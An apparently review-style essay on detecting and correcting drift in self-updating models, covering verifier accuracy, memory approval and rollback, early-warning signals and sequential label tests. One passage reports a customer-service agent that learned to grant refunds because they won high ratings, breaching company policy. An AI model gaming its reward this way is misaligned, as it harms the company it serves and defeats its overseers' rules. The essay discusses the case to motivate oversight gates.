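People can also say whether a prediction is right instead of giving the correct label. *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (2025) cites an earlier finding that such a judgment takes 1.6 seconds, with a 0.8 percent error rate. Choosing the correct label among 50 classes took 11.7 seconds, with a 12.7 percent error rate. At one request per batch, a CCC run would need about 117,000 answers. Judging predictions right or wrong would take 52 hours at that rate, and choosing among 50 labels would take 381. Choosing among CCC's 1,000 classes would presumably take longer.

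The paper's method uses these judgments as rewards of +1 and −1 on uncertain images and keeps learning from its own confident predictions on the rest. Niu and colleagues point out that such feedback reveals little about how to correct an error. With 1,000 classes, learning that one answer is wrong still leaves 999 possibilities.

### How accurate must a verifier be?

Generated data can contain too many examples for people to check, so developers use a verifier, such as a program that tests each answer, and train only on the examples it accepts. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this on problems with numerical solutions. Without a verifier, a model trained on 10 million generated examples did worse than the model that generated them, which had trained on only 200,000. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled.

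An imperfect verifier can be enough. Suppose a task has two possible labels, a share e of the generated labels is wrong, and the errors are scattered at random. The verifier accepts a share a of the correct examples and a share b of the wrong ones. Correct examples outnumber wrong ones in the accepted data if (1 − e)·a is larger than e·b, which means

e < a / (a + b).

How accurate a verifier must be depends on how often the generator errs. If 60 of every 100 labels are wrong, a verifier that accepts 80 percent of correct examples and 40 percent of wrong ones leaves 32 correct and 24 wrong. A model with enough data can then learn the right label. If the verifier instead accepts 60 percent of the wrong ones, 36 of them remain, and the model learns the wrong label. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites a theoretical result that uses the acceptance rates for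 correct and wrong examples to determine when an imperfect verifier is good enough for classification.

The condition has to hold for every kind of example. A verifier might accept 80 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones overall, but accept both equally often in one narrow subject. It would then provide no protection in that subject, and the overall rates would not show the problem.

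Another problem is that repeated rounds move the model toward the verifier's bias. Suppose the true value is 50 and the model's first estimate is 40. In each round, the model generates values spread evenly up to 10 on either side of its estimate, the verifier accepts those between 45 and 65, a range centered on 55, and the model retrains on the average of the accepted values. Its estimate rises to 47.5, 51.25 and about 53.1 in the first three rounds, then continues toward 55.

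| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 40 | 47.5 | 51.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 55 |
| Error | 10 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5 |

In the example above, the verifier improves the model for two rounds and then makes it worse, though the final error is still half the original. A developer who stopped checking against real data after the two good rounds would miss the reversal. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies repeated filtering by biased verifiers in linear regression and finds that whether filtering helps in the short term depends on the amount of generated data, the verifier's bias and how strictly it filters.

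### Approval and rollback

An agent's memory changes in separate, readable steps, so a person or a program can inspect each change before it takes effect. Chen and colleagues describe a scheme that selects updates using an estimate of how useful the change is and a check that the system is allowed to make it, and they stress that a useful change isn't necessarily permitted.

The customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds illustrates the difference. Refunds brought high ratings, so the lesson was useful by the measure the agent had. A gate based only on ratings would have admitted the lesson, while one that checked it against the company's refund policy could have stopped it. Such a gate can enforce only requirements that someone has written down.

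Review also takes time. If an agent writes 200 lessons a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the work takes more than three hours. An operator can instead review only the changes that will affect many later tasks and rely on rollback for the rest.

*ChronoMem* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps snapshots and version histories. The operator can restore an earlier state by giving its version number or describing it in ordinary words. According to the paper, some commercial services also offer rollback but have published no evaluation of how it affects an agent's behavior, and existing tests of agent memory assume that memory is never rolled back.

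A rollback restores the agent's memory but doesn't change the update process or the feedback the agent learns from. If customers keep giving high ratings for refunds, the agent can learn the same lesson again. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend testing a repaired agent after it resumes learning, to see whether the problem returns. A full rollback also loses good lessons learned since the snapshot, much as a full reset does in a classifier.

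### How long the tests ran

A short test can make a remedy look sound when it isn't, as happened with ETA on the 750,000-image stream. The table lists the longest tests described above.

| Remedy | Reference outside the loop | Length of test |
|---|---|---|
| RDumb, adaptive selective reset, EATA's penalty | Original weights | 7.5 million images per run |
| *RDumb++* | Original weights | 1 million images per run |
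| Frozen teacher | Original weights | CCC-Medium, and up to 100 passes through ImageNet-C |
| Votes from a slow copy | Original weights, in part | About 300 steps of 128 questions |
| One label per batch | Human labels | One pass through 15 kinds of damage |
| Perfect verifier | Correct solutions | One round with 10 million generated examples |

The remedies with the best long-run evidence add the least new information. Labels and verifiers can correct errors that the original weights can't, but these experiments mainly show short-term gains in accuracy from using them.

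### When the original model is wrong or out of date

Resets, penalties and frozen teachers all depend on the original model being a good place to return to. CCC can't test whether this stays true over time, because Press and colleagues deliberately held the unadapted model's accuracy constant throughout each run. In real use, the inputs may move steadily away from the training data. RDumb would then have to adapt more after each reset in the same 1,000 updates, until it could no longer do so in time.

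Adaptation can correct errors caused by a changed input, such as a dirty lens, and this accounts for most of the gains on CCC. But the methods that stabilize a model also retain errors that the original model makes on clean images. If it has learned to call one breed of dog by another's name, a reset restores the mistake, a penalty helps preserve it, and a frozen teacher keeps passing it to the student. Sójka and colleagues deliberately damaged the original weights with noise and found that frozen teachers kept their advantage in stability, though this stability does not ensure correct predictions.

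Labels can correct such a mistake if the correction lasts past the next reset. With 1,000 equally common classes and one label per batch, each class gets about one label between RDumb's resets, and the reset then discards what the model learned from it. An operator can instead store the labels, retrain the original model on some of them, test it on the rest, and make the retrained model the one the system resets to.

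## Can the drift be detected before performance falls?

An operator needs warning signals to decide when to roll back an agent's memory or pay for new labels, but not when a model simply resets every 1,000 updates. Some signals come from the system's own outputs, such as how confident its predictions are or how often its answers agree. These take almost no extra work to collect and are available for every input. Other signals compare the outputs with ground truth, so someone has to supply correct answers.

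An early warning has to appear before accuracy falls and should rarely appear otherwise. Studies of easily computed signals mostly test whether a repair method works better when it responds to the signal, rather than whether the signal meets these conditions.

### Predictions that crowd into a few classes

Lim and colleagues time their resets by "prediction concentration". For each batch, they average the raw scores that the network gives each class, turn the averages into a single set of probabilities p, and calculate

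C = Σ p ln p.

C is the negative entropy of the averaged prediction, so it rises as predictions concentrate in fewer classes. With ten classes, C is −2.30 if the probabilities are equal, −1.79 if one class has 50 percent, and −0.54 if one class has 90 percent, with the remainder split equally among the other classes in the last two cases. The method averages raw scores, so confident predictions count for more because their scores are larger. When the researchers averaged probabilities instead, the method reached only 0.69 percent accuracy on CCC-Hard.

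The paper reports a correlation of 0.88 between C and accuracy for ETA on CCC-Hard, and presents this as confirmation that C reliably detects a high risk of collapse. The positive sign is puzzling because a higher C, as the paper defines it, means more crowded predictions, which should go with lower accuracy.

Even a strong correlation doesn't show that concentration rises before accuracy falls, and Lim and colleagues note that their plot contains no information about time. Concentration is also part of the failure itself. A model that predicts only 100 of 1,000 equally common classes can't be more than 10 percent accurate, so C and accuracy would be correlated even if C gave no advance warning.

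One experiment suggests that there is little time to reset the model once drift begins. The method normally resets as soon as C exceeds its running average. Waiting until C was 0.01 above the average lowered ETA's accuracy over 20 rounds of image damage from 36.9 to 28.3 percent, below the 35.9 percent it reached with no resets. Some of that loss has another cause, because the method also pulls the model toward an average of its past weights, and waiting puts more damaged weights into that average.

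About 38 percent of the resets lowered accuracy over the next ten batches, by 2.5 points on average. This isn't exactly the false-alarm rate, because a reset can temporarily lower accuracy even when the model was about to fail. A batch can also look crowded because its images really come from few classes, and the operator can't tell without labels. In one test, Lim and colleagues found that a lower threshold improved accuracy even though it causes more unnecessary resets. Such a signal is good enough to trigger an automatic reset that takes little effort, but an engineer would waste a lot of time investigating every alarm.

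Mishra's method instead raises an alarm when the entropy of the predictions is more than k standard deviations from its recent average. The alarm responds to changes such as fog giving way to snow, whether or not the model is failing. Of the three values of k tried, 2.5 worked best. At that setting, if entropy followed a bell curve, there would be about 12 false alarms in every 1,000 checks.

### Distance from the original model

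In the two-class theory by Hoang and colleagues, collapse depends on the share of wrong labels, which no one can calculate without the right ones. Their method, PeTTA, measures displacement instead. It tracks the network's features, the numbers from which the last layer chooses a class, and keeps a running mean of each feature for every predicted class. The distance for one class is

γ = 1 − exp(−Σ (mᵢ − m⁰ᵢ)² / vᵢ),

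where mᵢ is the current mean of feature i, and m⁰ᵢ and vᵢ are its mean and variance on the original data. The distance is 0 at the start and approaches 1 as the features move away. If one feature moves by a full standard deviation, γ is 0.63, and it is also 0.63 if 100 features each move by a tenth of one.

PeTTA strengthens its penalty and slows its updates as γ rises. On repeated CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 72.9 percent with a penalty that varied with γ and 58.0 percent with a fixed one. On repeated ImageNet-C, varying the penalty made almost no difference (7.3 against 7.1 percent), and both versions did far worse than the unadapted model's 18.0 percent. Slowing the updates as well raised accuracy to 24.3 percent. The run that varied only the penalty therefore failed even though γ was available throughout. These averages can't show whether γ rose too late or the response to it was too weak.

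The measure also needs a small sample of the original data, but no labels. A simpler check is to count how often the updating model and the unadapted one disagree, which Lim and colleagues use as a sign of how far the images have shifted. But successful adaptation also produces disagreement. Their best method classified 42.8 percent of CCC-Medium images correctly and the unadapted model 16.9 percent, so the two must have disagreed on at least 25.9 percent of the images even though adaptation was improving accuracy.

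### Votes that stop changing

The best evidence of a signal that changes before accuracy falls comes from majority-vote training. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracks the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer changed since the previous step. During training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AMC problems, the flip rate rose sharply at first, while the correct answer still won the vote on over 31 percent of questions. The flip rate then fell as the votes settled, and accuracy dropped only afterwards.

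But the flip rate also falls when a model settles on correct answers. In the earlier example with two plausible answers, the favorite starts at 60 percent and each vote uses ten samples, so the majority changes from one vote to the next about 39 percent of the time. Once the favorite reaches 89 percent, the majority changes less than 1 percent of the time. These rates are the same whether the favorite is right or wrong.

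Lin and colleagues try to separate the two cases by recording whether the majority answer to a question ever changed often. If it did and the model now answers consistently, their method treats the question as high risk and skips many of its updates. It also slightly lowers the reward for questions where no other answer competed with the majority, in case the model was stuck on a wrong answer from the start. Neither history establishes which answer is correct, since a correct answer can also win after a close contest.

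Responding to these signals improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on four math tests from 42.3 to 45.5 percent. But when the researchers compared five versions of the training on two of the tests, flip rates differed widely while final accuracy was nearly the same. They don't give a false-alarm rate with these results.

The paper also argues that overall accuracy hides losses on individual questions. It reports that the Llama model got worse on 53.8 percent of the MATH-500 questions while its overall accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the paper puts the average loss on those questions at 63 points. That would lower overall accuracy by about 34 points, and the paper reports no gains on other questions large enough to offset it. The general point is sound, but the size of the losses is uncertain.

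### Variety in generated text

For generative models, Gu and colleagues propose the measure from their 50-generation experiment as an early warning. They combine n answers, each represented by m = 384 numbers, into a matrix G that records how widely the answers spread in every direction. The measure is

log det(G + δI) − m log n,

where δ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The determinant multiplies the spreads along perpendicular directions, so its logarithm adds up their logarithms. Suppose there are two directions, with spreads of 4 and 1. If the second shrinks to 0.01, the total spread falls only from 5 to 4.01, but the sum of logarithms falls from 1.4 to −3.2. Losing one kind of variety therefore has a large effect. The last term corrects for sample size, because doubling the number of answers would otherwise add 266 to the score.

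When the model carried its weights forward, the measure fell from the start and dropped much faster around generation 20. Gu and colleagues say that the warning often comes before visible repetition. But an alarm set at a fall of 130 would have gone off by generation 6 in both runs, including the one that restarted from the base model and soon leveled off. An alarm set at 200 would have gone off only in the run that later lost most of its variety, but an operator would have had to know that threshold in advance. One run of each kind, on one collection of software documentation, is too little to estimate the false alarm rate.

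The researchers also offer a cautious version that doesn't assume the measured answers are typical of the rest. It fell by 142 in the restarted run but by only 2 in the run with carried-forward weights, which was the worse case. They interpret a gap between the two versions as a sign of early collapse. But the gap was still there at generation 50, so an operator can't tell from it how early the warning is.

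### Estimating influence from three successive models

When predictions change their own outcomes, the operator can estimate how strong the feedback is. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough. In the watch-time example, the site's predictions for a video were 14, 12 and 11 minutes. The first retraining changed the prediction by −2 and the second by −1, so the estimated influence is

β = (11 − 12) / (12 − 14) = 0.5.

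The part that doesn't depend on the prediction is 12 − 0.5 × 14 = 5 minutes, so the loop will settle at 5 / (1 − 0.5) = 10 minutes. If training includes a penalty δ on large predictions, the operator multiplies the ratio by 1 + δ. The method works during the first rounds, so it can detect runaway growth before the predictions have moved far. It can also estimate a separate influence for each video.

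The calculation assumes that nothing else changes between rounds. Suppose the video becomes more popular for outside reasons after the first retraining, and its own merits now earn 6 minutes instead of 5. The third prediction is 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12, the same as the second. The ratio is then zero, so the operator would wrongly conclude that the predictions have no influence. Hardt points out that the ratio does not isolate the predictions' influence when the environment varies.

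The method also assumes that each model fits unlimited data exactly. Later in the same example, the predictions are 10.5, 10.25 and 10.125. If the last one were 0.1 too high, the estimate would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Once a loop has settled, the predictions stop changing and the ratio becomes 0/0, so the operator would have to disturb the loop on purpose to learn anything. If the site raised its predictions for the two equally good videos by 0.1 hours each, the next retraining would keep 0.02 of the change for one and 0.06 for the other, showing that their influences are 0.2 and 0.6.

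### Why a stable error raises no alarm

Most signals based on a system's own output detect change or lost variety, so they can miss a stable error. A system that is consistently wrong can still predict every class, with high confidence and votes that no longer flip, just as a working system does. Alarms that compare a reading with its own recent average can also miss a slow drift, because the drift moves the average too.

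*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* makes the limit precise for majority votes by separating two sources of error. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a limited sample may produce a different majority from the model's most probable answer. With two possible answers, let V be the chance of such a sampling accident. The vote is wrong with probability V if the model's favorite is right and 1 − V if it is wrong. For m samples and a probability ρ of answering correctly,

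V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

More samples reduce V, which helps only if the model's most likely answer is right. If the model gives the wrong answer 60 percent of the time, a vote among 11 samples is wrong 75 percent of the time, and a vote among 101 samples is wrong 98 percent of the time. Low agreement can therefore be a sign of a sampling accident. For this reason, the paper's method updates more cautiously when votes are divided. It matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

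The paper concludes that, without outside supervision, there is generally no way to tell when a model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers "12" in 60 percent of its attempts and "15" in the rest. Its samples, votes and confidence would be the same whether the correct answer was 12 or 15, so nothing calculated from them can separate the two cases. An operator may know from past labels that such majorities are usually right, but those labels are themselves outside supervision. That knowledge can also go out of date, because training raises agreement among the model's answers whether or not they improve.

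The forecasts of lock-in for multiple-choice answers have the same limit. They estimate which letter the system will settle on, but someone still has to check whether that letter is correct.

### What it costs to check

Checking against labels is often cheaper than one might expect. Suppose accuracy is known to have been 80 percent, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 75. The operator accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall of that size. The number of randomly chosen outputs to label is about

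n = [(1.645 · √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 · √(0.75 × 0.25)) / 0.05]² ≈ 420.

The factors 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard normal curve for a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection. The number of samples needed rises steeply as the fall to be detected gets smaller.

| Accuracy falls from 80 percent to | 79 | 78 | 75 | 70 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | 10,000 | 2,500 | 420 | 110 | 30 |

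*Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* cites a figure of 1.6 seconds per right-or-wrong judgment for simple images. At that rate, 420 judgments take 11 minutes. If a specialist needs five minutes for each, they take 35 hours. The operator also needs to know the baseline accuracy. If no one measured it at release, and the operator has to estimate it from stored outputs, the comparison takes about 860 labels from each period.

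An operator can label fewer inputs by running the unadapted model alongside the updating one. When the two give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so only their disagreements need labels. Suppose they disagree on 15 percent of inputs, with the unadapted model right on 10 percent and the updating model right on 5. Detecting this 5-point gap takes about 370 inputs, but the operator labels only about 55 of them. The comparison shows whether updating has done harm but misses outside changes that hurt both models equally.

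An error that falls mostly on one group can still have little effect on average accuracy. In the two-class example with a displaced center, the overall error rate rose only from 15.9 to 16.3 percent, a change that would take about 36,000 labels to detect. The share of missed cases in the affected class rose from 16 to 21 percent, which would take about 320 labeled examples from that class to detect. An operator who knows which groups matter should sample each of them separately.

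### Testing after every label

A system that keeps updating needs repeated checks, and repeating them makes a false alarm more likely. If an operator runs the 420-label test every week for a year and accuracy never falls, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 percent.

A sequential test avoids this by controlling the risk of a false alarm over the whole period. The operator starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each labeled prediction. A correct prediction multiplies the score by 0.75/0.80, or 0.9375, and a wrong one by 0.25/0.20, or 1.25. The alarm goes off if the score reaches 20.

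At 80 percent accuracy, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.9375 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 1, and at higher accuracy it is below 1. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, the score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. This holds even if the model changes between labels, as long as its accuracy stays at 80 percent or above. If accuracy is 75 percent from the start, the alarm takes about 400 labels on average to go off, compared with about 60 if accuracy is 60 percent.

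A fall that comes late takes longer to detect because the score tends to shrink while accuracy is at 80 percent. After 1,000 labels at that accuracy, the score would typically need about 950 more at 75 percent to return to 1. The operator can prevent this delay by raising the score back to 1 whenever it drops below 1. This gives up the lifetime guarantee but still limits how often false alarms occur. With the alarm threshold at 10,000 instead of 20, false alarms are at least 10,000 labels apart on average, and detecting a fall to 75 percent takes roughly 1,250 labels.

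These guarantees require the operator to choose inputs at random and record each prediction before the model trains on the label. Labels from user complaints don't qualify, because users complain mostly about errors they notice. A sequential test can also run on entropy without labels, but its guarantee then covers only false alarms about a change in entropy, not a change in accuracy.

The labels must also be independent of the predictions. A prediction that helps cause its own outcome, as in the medical examples, counts as correct and moves the score further from the level that triggers the alarm.
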